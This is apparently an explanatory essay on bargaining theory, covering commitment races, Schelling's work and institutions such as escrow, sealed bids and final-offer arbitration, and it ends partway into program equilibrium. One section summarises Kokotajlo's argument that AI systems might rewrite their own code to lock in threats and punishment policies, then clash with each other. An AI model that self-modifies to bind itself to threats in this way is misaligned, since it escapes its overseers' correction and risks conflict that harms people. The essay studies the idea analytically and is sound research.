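# Human institutions for simultaneous and conditional commitment, and what they show about bargaining between AI agents

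## Why committing first pays, and five institutions that reduce the pressure

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. For example, a general might burn the bridge behind his own army, or a buyer might agree to owe a penalty if she pays above a certain price. Commitments make contracts and treaties possible. They also give an advantage in disputes to whoever commits first, because the other side then has to adapt. The resulting incentive to commit before the other side is called first-mover pressure. When both sides feel it, they may enter a commitment race, in which each hurries to bind itself and they end up with hasty, incompatible demands.

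People, firms and states have several institutions that reduce the pressure to commit first, including escrow, sealed bids, simultaneous prisoner exchanges, final-offer arbitration, and arbitration clauses agreed in advance. Not all of them were designed for this purpose. Writers on AI have returned to this old problem because a computer program might commit faster and more visibly than any person can.

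### A game of chicken

Two drivers, Ann and Bob, approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can swerve or go straight. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second, and higher is better.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by going straight if he expects Ann to swerve (7 against 6), and by swerving if he expects her to go straight (2 against 0), so the payoffs alone do not determine who gives way.

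Suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Bob watches. She can now only go straight, so Bob gets 2 if he swerves and 0 if he goes straight. He swerves, and Ann gets 7. If Bob had thrown his wheel out first, he would have got 7 and Ann 2. Ann gains by giving up her ability to steer, but only because Bob knows she has done it.

In fog, each driver might throw the wheel away without seeing that the other has done so. Neither could then give way, and both would get 0, which is less than either would have got by giving way.

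A sensible driver might still run that risk. Ann cannot see whether Bob has already thrown his wheel away, and she thinks the chance that he has is *p*. If she throws hers, she expects 7(1 − *p*), since she gets 7 if Bob can still swerve and nothing if he cannot. If Bob would swerve whenever he still has his wheel, then keeping hers and swerving gives her an expected 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so throwing is better only when *p* is below 1/3. But if Bob is about to throw his wheel unless she throws hers first, waiting gives her 2 whether or not he has already thrown it, so throwing is better whenever 7(1 − *p*) exceeds 2, or *p* is below 5/7. Fear that Bob will commit first therefore raises the highest chance of a crash she will accept from 33 per cent to 71 per cent.

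The economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) analyses a similar game without cars. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it alone, and each loses 1 if both claim it. When they share an understanding of whose asset it is, one claims and the other defers. Without that understanding, the game has a symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it alone. Each then claims with probability 99 per cent and expects to gain zero. A rule that both know beforehand, about who yields or what happens if nobody does, is therefore worth a great deal to them jointly, even if it favours one of them.

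### Schelling on binding oneself

The classic account of commitment is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose second chapter is his article *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He had the idea as a graduate student and then, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), saw it in practice repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

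The essay starts from a puzzle about two people who can both gain from a deal. Each knows that the other would take less rather than have no deal, so whatever division they name, at least one of them would retreat from it if pushed. Schelling's answer was that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly and irreversibly give up the freedom to retreat.

Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also saw that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment by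 contract therefore moves the negotiation to the third party, and it holds only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to deal.

Outside such invented bets, Schelling described several ways people bind themselves in practice. Some physically remove the option of backing down, by burning bridges behind them or by placing a small force of troops where it cannot escape and so must resist. Others pledge their reputation in public. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. After that, they cannot accept less without losing their posts. The tactic works only if outsiders can see both the opening demand and the final settlement, which is why, Schelling noted, two sides that both fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret.

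A party can also commit itself by delegating. For example, a board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and then cannot meet to raise the limit for months. Or the principal hands the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Schelling treated all of these as ways to get the first move. He distinguished them from threats, which fix a response to the other side's choice. A threat is one kind of conditional commitment, which binds only if the other side does a stated thing or has committed to doing it. A unilateral commitment, like Ann's, binds regardless of what the other side does.

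He also described the race, four years before the book, by imagining a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever makes the first offer in those words wins, and bargaining is over. If the two parties deal by post, however, an offer binds when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Two incompatible offers can then cross in the post, and there is no sale even though a range of prices would have suited both parties. A party known to be out of reach of messages has the advantage in this setting, because news of the other's commitment cannot stop him from making his own.

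According to Schelling, two things limited the danger. First, each party can foresee that the letters may cross, which discourages both from signing. Second, real societies have no universal formula for commitment like "cross my heart", and the devices they do have are mostly ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. This second limit depends on human institutions and psychology, so it may not apply to other kinds of bargainer.

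### The commitment-race argument about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems might lack it. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Unless it cares enough about its reputation, it will also give in to a credible threat, because resisting would leave it worse off than yielding. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Both can work this out, so both want to commit as early as possible.

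The order of commitment depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, not on the clock. Each agent learns about the other as it reasons, and adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose a system built in 2030 fixes its bargaining policy before it has studied a rival built in 2028. If the older system can predict that policy and has not yet settled its own, the younger one has moved first. Schelling's correspondent who cannot receive letters has the same advantage. Learning about the other side ordinarily helps a negotiator, but it can also cause an agent to move second.

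Agents that commit without knowing about each other can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Both rules are reasonable accounts of fairness, but they often recommend different divisions. Years later the systems meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight.

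Kokotajlo responded to the objection that a clever system would see this coming. He replied that the motive to influence others leads the system to commit earlier, when it knows less than it soon would. Each agent gains by cutting its own thinking short, even though they would all be better off if they all thought longer.

He gave several reasons for expecting the problem to be worse among AI systems than among people. An AI system can commit more easily because it can alter its own code, whereas people can seldom make themselves resolute for life just by deciding to. It can also make its commitments credible more easily, especially where agents base their decisions on predictions of each other's reasoning, because an agent can't bluff an observer who follows its reasoning. A system may adopt an "updateless" policy, acting on the plan it would have chosen before it learned the facts of its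 situation, which amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Finally, some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation may restrain them less than it does people.

This argument is informal, with no model or data behind it. Kokotajlo labelled his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and ended by saying he was not certain the problem was a big one. Much depends on the premise that an agent yields to any credible commitment it learns of, and critics answer that a well-designed agent would not reward such commitments. Ease and credibility are also separate claims, because editing code makes it easy to commit, but the other side still needs a way to tell which code is running. If both claims hold, though, Schelling's "cross my heart" society is no longer hypothetical, and AI agents lack the main thing that slows the race to commit first among people.

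### Three harms

The examples so far contain two distinct harms, and a third often travels with them.

One harm is exploitation of the second mover, as when Bob gets 2 and Ann gets 7. The parties do reach an outcome, but it is lopsided in favor of whoever committed first. Both parties hurry to avoid this harm.

The two sides can also lock in incompatible demands, as when both drivers throw their steering wheels out of the window or the two letters cross, and then everyone loses. Schelling observed that even when both sides would like to undo their commitments, each way of undoing them leads to a different settlement, so they quarrel again over which way to use.

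The remaining harm, being cheated after performing first, arises in a different sort of game. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays first loses all leverage over the other. Both can see this, so neither pays. Unlike in a commitment race, nobody wants to go first, and the parties suffer from having too little power to commit. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets others rely on the corporation's promises. For the Red Cross case, he proposed splitting the gift into many small payments, so that neither person ever risks more than one instalment. Older remedies included exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass.

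So making all commitments harder would be a poor solution. It might slow the race to commit first, but it would also block exchanges that depend on a binding promise.

### Five institutions

Escrow guards against cheating. A buyer deposits money with a third party, who pays the seller if the goods arrive as described and otherwise returns the deposit. Neither side has to perform first and trust the other to follow, but they must, as Schelling put it, find someone they both trust to hold the stakes. Escrow doesn't determine the price, so the two sides can still race to commit to one before the buyer deposits any money.

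A simultaneous prisoner exchange is meant to prevent the same harm without anyone having to hold the prisoners in between. Two governments bring their captives to an agreed place and release them at the same moment, or in matched steps so that each can stop if the other does. The goal is a fair exchange, in which either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. The governments bargain earlier over who counts as a fair swap for whom, and the handover does not protect that bargaining.

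Sealed bids protect the second mover from exploitation. Each party fixes its offer before learning the other's, and someone then opens both together. Neither party can adapt to the other's offer, so submitting early brings no advantage. The two demands may still add up to more than there is to share, in which case the rules impose a default outcome. A mediator can soften such a failure by declaring only whether the two offers are compatible, without revealing either. Schelling noted that the parties cannot do this for themselves, because nobody can convincingly promise to forget a number.

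Final-offer arbitration mainly keeps incompatible demands from ending in deadlock. Each side submits a final offer, and the arbitrator must adopt one of the two unchanged as the award, whereas in conventional arbitration the arbitrator may impose any settlement. An extreme offer is risky because the arbitrator may pick the other one. Where the rules require both sides to submit their offers at the same time, the procedure also protects the side that would otherwise have moved second, as sealed bids do.

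An arbitration clause is an agreement, made before any dispute, to send future disputes to a named procedure. It prevents deadlock, because the arbitrator decides even if neither side yields. It also weakens the advantage of committing first, because a party's public vow to accept nothing less does not bind the arbitrator. For the clause to work, Schelling argues, the parties must either give the arbitrator power to punish them or surrender something they value. Procedures adopted only after a quarrel starts can come too late, because a party that has already committed irrevocably has no reason to submit a sealed bid or accept an arbitrator. People who sign a clause at the start of their dealings are easier to bring to agreement, since they seldom know yet which of them would commit first.

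## Theory of simultaneous submissions: demands, sealed bids and final offers

Simultaneous submission removes the advantage of going first, but the two offers may be incompatible. Game theorists have studied three procedures that handle incompatible offers differently. In the Nash demand game, both sides get nothing. In a sealed-bid double auction, the buyer and seller keep what they already had if the bid is below the asking price. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator chooses one of the two offers, which is then binding on both sides.

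### Claims on a fixed sum

Suppose Ann and Bob each write down a claim on 100 without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

If Ann expects Bob to claim 40, her best claim is 60, since 59 wastes a unit and 61 gets her nothing. If Bob expects her to claim 60, his best claim is 40. So 60–40 is an equilibrium, but the same reasoning supports 50–50, 99–1 and every other pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) makes this point about its own version of the game. Both claiming 100 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither could do better by lowering their claim alone.

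If Ann could announce a binding claim first, she would claim 99 and Bob would take the remaining 1. Sealing the claims removes that advantage but doesn't help either of them decide what to claim.

Nash narrowed the possibilities by making the amount to be shared uncertain, so that the chance *P* that the two claims fit within it falls smoothly as their total rises. If Ann raises her claim *x* by one unit, she gains about *P* in expectation and loses *x* times the resulting drop in *P*. At her best claim, the gain equals the loss, so *x* equals *P* divided by the drop. Bob faces the same *P* and the same drop, so his claim equals hers, provided both care only about the expected amount. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) uses a similar trade-off. Each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is a 50–50 split, but a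 player who is more risk-averse than the other gets less.

The outcome can also depend on who proposes the division after the players have made their commitments. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, two players divide 12 euros. Both may first commit to a minimum share, and then the proposer suggests a division that the responder accepts or rejects. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 and the responder nothing. Committing can't help the proposer and may hurt her, because she can wait, see the responder's minimum and claim whatever it leaves. A responder who works this out should commit to 10. In the laboratory, however, both players committed to roughly equal shares, and in late rounds they lost almost none of the money to disagreement.

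### Commitments that may fail

Most real commitments can be undone at some loss. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, included this possibility in the first formal model of Schelling's argument. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

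*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model in a simpler form. Each side independently has probability *q* of being effectively unable to back down, and otherwise can do so without penalty. Dutta proves that for any *q* there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

The reason is easiest to see in a variant where both sides' costs become public after the demands. Suppose Ann and Bob plan to claim 50 each, *q* is 20 per cent, and Ann considers claiming almost everything instead. With probability 16 per cent she is stuck with her claim while Bob is free to retreat, so he yields and she gets nearly 100. With probability 4 per cent both are stuck and she gets nothing. In the remaining 80 per cent of cases she is free to retreat and take the 50 that Bob's claim leaves her.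 The gamble is worth about 56 to her, so she makes the larger claim. If *q* is 60 per cent, the same gamble is worth only 44 and she is better off claiming half.

Weak commitments are tempting here because a party can probably get out of them. More dependable commitments remove that temptation but do not ensure agreement, since there is an equilibrium at high *q* too in which both parties overclaim. When *q* is 90 per cent, the parties in that equilibrium lose the whole sum 81 per cent of the time.

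Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, each attempt to commit costs a small amount, and chance alone decides whether it holds. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and the parties are dividing 100, which they would split equally if neither were committed. Nobody would pay to commit to half, because a party that stays uncommitted gets half from an uncommitted opponent and whatever a committed opponent leaves. Parties would therefore pay to commit only to claims above half, and two such claims always add up to more than 100.

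If commitments never fail, one party may claim everything while the other makes no commitment. But if neither knows which should give way, each claims everything with probability 98 per cent, and in about 96 per cent of such meetings both get nothing. This is close to what happens in Myerson's game, where two people claim the same asset without a shared understanding of whose it is.

If commitments sometimes fail, the lopsided but peaceful outcomes disappear too. Suppose Bob tries to commit to taking everything. If he succeeds, Ann gets nothing no matter what she does, and if he fails, she does better if she is committed. So if the price of committing is low enough, both try to commit to taking everything, and the talks collapse when both succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

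Dutta attributes the bleak result to the assumption that a commitment is equally likely to hold however greedy it is. His model drops that assumption. In it, the cost of backing down can take any value over a range, and both sides observe the costs with slight error. A greedier claim by Ann then leaves Bob less to gain from yielding, so he is more likely to hold out. Disagreement never occurs in equilibrium if both face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. So the danger of simultaneous commitment depends a good deal on whether a committed bargainer still weighs what it would lose by holding out.

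The results are somewhat milder when bargaining continues over time. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments last and then decay at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible offers and agree when one of the commitments decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models repeated rounds and finds that bargainers agree immediately if they know each other well enough to drop any plan when another would make them both better off.

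With three or more parties, the risk of delay depends heavily on how many must consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, each party can try to commit to a minimum share before every round of talks. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all parties commit as aggressively as they can, each counting on the others' commitments to fail. If commitments are unlikely enough to hold, every equilibrium in which the parties use the same strategy from round to round involves delay. The problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. Requiring the consent of all but one party removes the delay entirely, because whoever proposes a deal can leave out the party that demands the most, so no party wants to be the one demanding the most.

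### Commitments seen through noise

In the models so far, neither side sees the other's demand until both have submitted. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied the case where the second mover sees the first move, but with occasional errors. He found that even a small chance of error eliminates the first mover's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested his claim on a small game that also shows the reasoning behind it. A leader and a follower each choose left or right. The table gives their payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

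| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader goes right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always earns more by matching the leader. If she can see the leader's choice, he goes left, she follows, and he gets 4.80. If they choose simultaneously, right is better for the leader whatever she does, so both go right and he gets 3.20.

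Now suppose the follower is certain that the leader will go left, and she receives a report of his choice that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. She will treat any report of "right" as an error and go left anyway. But then the leader can go right and collect 6.40, so he would not go left as she expected. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both go right, as they would if she received no report.

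van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out randomisation. In the game above, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader goes left 99 per cent of the time. The follower always believes a report of "left", and goes left about 49 per cent of the time after a report of "right". The leader then expects about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed more generally that, leaving aside special cases, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small.

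Huck and Müller's subjects behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1 per cent errors, 13 of 20 leaders went left in the opening round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's logic seems to have had some influence on beginners when the noise was noticeable, and that influence faded as they gained experience.

The leader can also lose the advantage of commitment if the follower has to pay to see the leader's move. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost can leave the players with the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. A follower who can predict the move has no reason to pay to see it, so the leader gains nothing from restraint. The leader's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

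These results matter for sealed offers because they suggest that partly obscuring an early offer does little to protect the second mover. If news of an early bid leaks, even with a few errors, the bidder may keep nearly all the advantage of moving first.

### Sealed bids between a buyer and a seller

Unlike Ann and Bob, a buyer and a seller usually don't know roughly how much there is to share, because each knows only what the good is worth to himself. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure in which both submit sealed offers. In the version that *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) also studies, they trade at a price halfway between the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

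Suppose the good is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, where the two values are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both sides bid honestly, they would trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*. But a buyer who bids *v* gives up part of his profit whenever the seller asks for less, so he bids below *v*. The seller asks for more than *c* for the same reason.

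How far should the buyer go? Let *F*(*b*) be the chance that the seller asks no more than *b*, and *f*(*b*) the density of asks at that point. Raising the bid slightly wins some extra trades, each worth *v* − *b* to the buyer, at a rate of *f*(*b*). It also raises the price by half the increase on every trade he would have made anyway. At the best bid the two effects balance:

(*v* − *b*) *f*(*b*) = *F*(*b*)/2

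Now suppose that asks rise in a straight line with the seller's cost, starting from a lowest ask *A*. The asks are then evenly spread, so *F*(*b*)/*f*(*b*) is simply *b* − *A*, and the buyer's best bid is

*b* = 2*v*/3 + *A*/3

The seller's problem is the mirror image. If *B* is the highest bid any buyer makes, his best ask is

*a* = 2*c*/3 + *B*/3

The lowest ask comes from a seller with *c* = 0, so *A* = *B*/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with *v* = 1, so *B* = 2/3 + *A*/3. Solving the two equations gives *A* = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4. In equilibrium, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

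The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's bid, 2*v*/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's ask, 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so the buyer's value *v* must exceed the seller's cost *c* by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62. A seller with a cost of 0.5 asks about 0.58, and they trade at 0.60. If the seller's cost is 0.6, he asks 0.65 and there is no sale, although both could have gained from one.

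About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting meetings where no trade is worthwhile as zero. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain realised is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or 84 per cent of 1/6.

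If the seller can instead commit to a price first, and the buyer can only take it or leave it, a seller with cost *c* does best by asking (1 + *c*)/2. On average he gains about 0.083 and the buyer about 0.042, which together come to 75 per cent of the possible gains. With sealed bids, each side averages about 0.070. Each would therefore still prefer to name the price first, but the sealed procedure prevents both from doing so and gives them a larger combined gain.

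Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can capture all of the gains from trade when the two values are private and independent, their ranges overlap, either side may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. To make honesty worthwhile for both sides, the buyer must pay no more than the seller's cost, whatever value he reports, and the seller must receive the buyer's full value. Somebody then has to cover the difference on every trade, and in the example above that difference is the entire gain from trading. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the linear equilibrium already does as well as any procedure can without a subsidy, so no other unsubsidised procedure could recover the missing 16 per cent.

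The two sides may not find that equilibrium. If buyers always bid 0 and sellers always ask 1, nobody trades and nobody can gain by changing alone. If everyone expects a price of 1/2, buyers and sellers who can accept that price name it, the others stay out, and trade yields 75 per cent of the possible gains. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose results range from the best attainable to zero. It calls this discouraging for practical use unless bargainers keep to straight-line strategies. Subjects roughly kept to such strategies in the eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*.

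### Final offers before an arbitrator

In both procedures above, the sides get no deal if their offers are incompatible. An arbitrator can impose a settlement instead, but this may remove their reason to compromise. Carl Stevens made this argument against conventional arbitration in 1966, and Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, connects it to the suspicion that arbitrators split the difference. Suppose a union asks for a wage of 120, an employer offers 100, and both expect the arbitrator to split the difference and award 110. If the union lowers its demand to 116, the expected award drops to 108. Each concession moves the expected award against the side that makes it, by half the size of the concession. Both sides therefore do better to hold out for extreme figures and let the arbitrator decide, which is known as the chilling effect.

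Kritikos recalls a historical claim of this kind, which Borchardt made in 1990. Borchardt argued that German unions in the late 1920s demanded too much because they expected arbitrators to grant half of what they asked for, while employers offered no increase. He thought the resulting wages deepened the depression and so helped the Nazis win votes. His thesis was controversial.

The strength of the chilling effect depends on how far arbitrators tend to split the difference between the two offers. Farber and Bazerman, in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases. Their results supported a model in which a conventional award combines the two offers with the arbitrator's own view of what the facts justify, using weights that depend on how far apart the offers are. If arbitrators give less weight to offers that are far apart, a party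 gains less from making an extreme demand.

Stevens's remedy was final-offer arbitration. In Farber and Bazerman's model, the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the award he thinks appropriate.

The equilibrium offers follow from that rule. Let *L* be the employer's offer, *H* the union's, and *M* their midpoint. Neither side knows the arbitrator's preferred award, but both treat it as drawn from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Let *F* be the probability that the preferred award falls below *M*, in which case the employer wins, and let *f* be the density at *M*.

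If the union raises its offer by a small amount, it gains that amount in the cases it wins, which have probability 1 − *F*. But *M* moves up by half as much, so some awards switch to the employer's offer, and each switch costs the union *H* − *L*. At its best offer,

1 − *F* = (*H* − *L*) *f*/2

The employer goes through the same calculation from the other side, and its best offer satisfies

*F* = (*H* − *L*) *f*/2

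Both conditions can hold only if *F* is 1/2. The midpoint *M* is therefore *m*, each side wins half the time, and the gap between the offers is 1/*f*. A normal density at its mean is 1/(*s*√(2π)), which gives

*H* − *L* = *s*√(2π), or about 2.5*s*

If both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average award, then with *m* = 100 and *s* = 10 the employer offers about 87.5 and the union about 112.5.

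Final-offer arbitration therefore limits how extreme the offers are, but a gap remains between them, and it narrows only as the arbitrator becomes easier to predict. The award is also riskier, because it always differs from the mean by 12.5, whereas an arbitrator who imposed his own view would typically differ from it by about 10. Parties who dislike risk would both prefer to settle near 100, and this pressure to settle before the arbitrator decides is much of the procedure's appeal. Bazerman and Farber's *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* starts from the observation that parties settle much more often under final-offer than under conventional arbitration, though some laboratory experiments have found no such difference.

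The formula does not include either side's needs. Crawford made this criticism in 1979, arguing that the procedure pushes negotiators towards what they think the arbitrator wants, so their offers reflect their guesses about him rather than their own preferences. If a settlement would suit both sides unusually well for reasons the arbitrator does not know, the procedure does not help them find it.

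The formula also implies that risk-neutral parties gain nothing by committing first. Whatever one party gains from the award, the other loses, and in a game of that kind with an equilibrium in fixed offers, the order of moves does not affect what each can secure. A union that publicly and irrevocably announced 112.5 would still expect an average award of 100 once the employer had chosen its best reply, the same as if the union had waited. In the Nash demand game, by contrast, a first mover who can bind herself takes nearly everything. An arbitrator who will rule whether or not anyone yields therefore removes the reward for committing first, even when the offers are not sealed. Order can matter again if the parties dislike risk, because some outcomes are then worse for both of them and one side may gain by threatening the other with those outcomes.

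## Theory of conditional commitments and mediators

Sealed offers and final-offer arbitration help when both sides want to commit first. But when two people have to carry out a deal, each would rather go second, because whoever goes first may be cheated. A conditional commitment ("I will if you will") removes that risk. However, if each side's promise depends on the other's, the two promises may not determine what either side does.

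### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose Ann and Bob can each cooperate or defect. The following payoffs, with Ann's listed first, come from *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023).

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| Ann defects | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ann gains by defecting whether Bob cooperates (7 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −5), and the same is true for Bob. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

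If Ann binds herself to cooperate, Bob defects and she gets −5. If she instead binds herself to do whatever Bob does, he gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates. Ann runs no risk, but she must be able to respond after Bob has acted.

Suppose Bob also promises to match Ann. Both keep their promises if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect, so the promises don't determine which will happen. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out this problem in *A commitment folk theorem*, along with a worse one. If Ann promises to match Bob and Bob promises to do the opposite of Ann, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Their example is two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each would have to charge $50 less than the other. A promise to match any competitor's advertised price avoids this problem, because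 both shops print their prices before anyone applies the promise.

### Ratification thresholds and assurance contracts

Many treaties and fundraising drives make commitments binding only once they reach a set threshold. A state that ratifies such a treaty early has no duties under it until enough others have ratified. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse-gas emissions, had joined. Similarly, in an assurance contract, private people pledge money to a common project, and nobody pays unless the pledges reach a target.

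Suppose ten households want a flood wall that costs 1,000 and is worth 150 to each. Each may pledge 100, and the pledges bind only if all ten pledge. If the other nine pledge, a household gains 50 by pledging too. Otherwise, its pledge doesn't bind and it pays nothing. Pledging is therefore never worse than refusing, although everyone refusing is still an equilibrium because one pledge alone changes nothing.

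The result changes if the wall costs 700 and seven pledges are enough. A household that refuses while seven others pledge gets the wall free and gains 150 instead of 50. The first three households to announce irrevocably that they will never pledge leave the other seven to pay, so households again have a reason to commit first. If four do so without knowing about each other, nobody gets a wall. Requiring all ten pledges removes the reward for refusing outright, but it gives every household a veto, which it can use to demand a smaller contribution. Miettinen and Vanberg found that, for this reason, commitments delay agreement when bargaining requires unanimity.

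### A folk theorem for commitments

Kalai and colleagues offer a more general solution. Each party chooses a commitment device, such as an agent with fixed instructions. The device's action depends on which device the other party chose, not on the action that the other device produces, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions. Howard had tried to avoid circular promises in 1971 with an endless hierarchy of reactions to reactions, but his model found few applications.

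Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs above, if Bob hires a flexible lawyer, Ann gets 2 by doing the same, 0 by hiring a tough lawyer or being aggressive without a lawyer, and −5 by cooperating without one. If Bob does anything else, hiring a flexible lawyer is still at least as good for Ann as any alternative. Both spouses can therefore hire flexible lawyers and get 2 each without the law forcing either to hire anyone.

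The theorem covers every two-person game with finitely many actions. In each game, a single collection of voluntary devices can support, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. Some combination of actions, possibly chosen by lottery, must produce those payoffs, and each party must get at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem because it resembles a well-known result about repeated games, where the threat of later punishment supports the same range of payoffs.

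In the proof, each party submits a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two proposals are identical, the contract adds the numbers, drops any whole part and uses the remainder to draw the outcome from the lottery. For example, if Ann submits 0.7 and Bob submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the contract uses 0.3. As long as one of them picks a number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If the proposals differ, each party plays its fallback, which in equilibrium is the action that most limits the other's payoff.

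In Ann and Bob's dilemma, each can secure 0 by defecting, so the theorem allows very unequal results. Suppose both submit a lottery with a 3/4 chance that they both cooperate and a 1/4 chance that Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann's expected payoff is then 3.25 and Bob's is 0.25. Bob has no reason to submit anything else, because he would get 0 if their submissions didn't match.

The devices therefore protect both parties from being cheated without settling the terms. If Ann proposes the unequal lottery and Bob proposes that they always cooperate, the proposals don't match and both get 0. If Ann can submit her device first, visibly and irrevocably, Bob has to take 0.25 or nothing. The parties now compete to commit first to a device instead of an action, and their contest resembles the Nash demand game.

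Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They imagine a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office stocked with many contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They expect the two to choose the same contract if they can talk beforehand without binding themselves. That is plausible when both mainly want a deal, but the talk must be non-binding, or one side could use it to commit first. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Efficiency alone wouldn't help Bob, since the split of 3.25 and 0.25 is already efficient.

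### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can serve as commitment devices. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program that acts for them, and each program can read the other's source code. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

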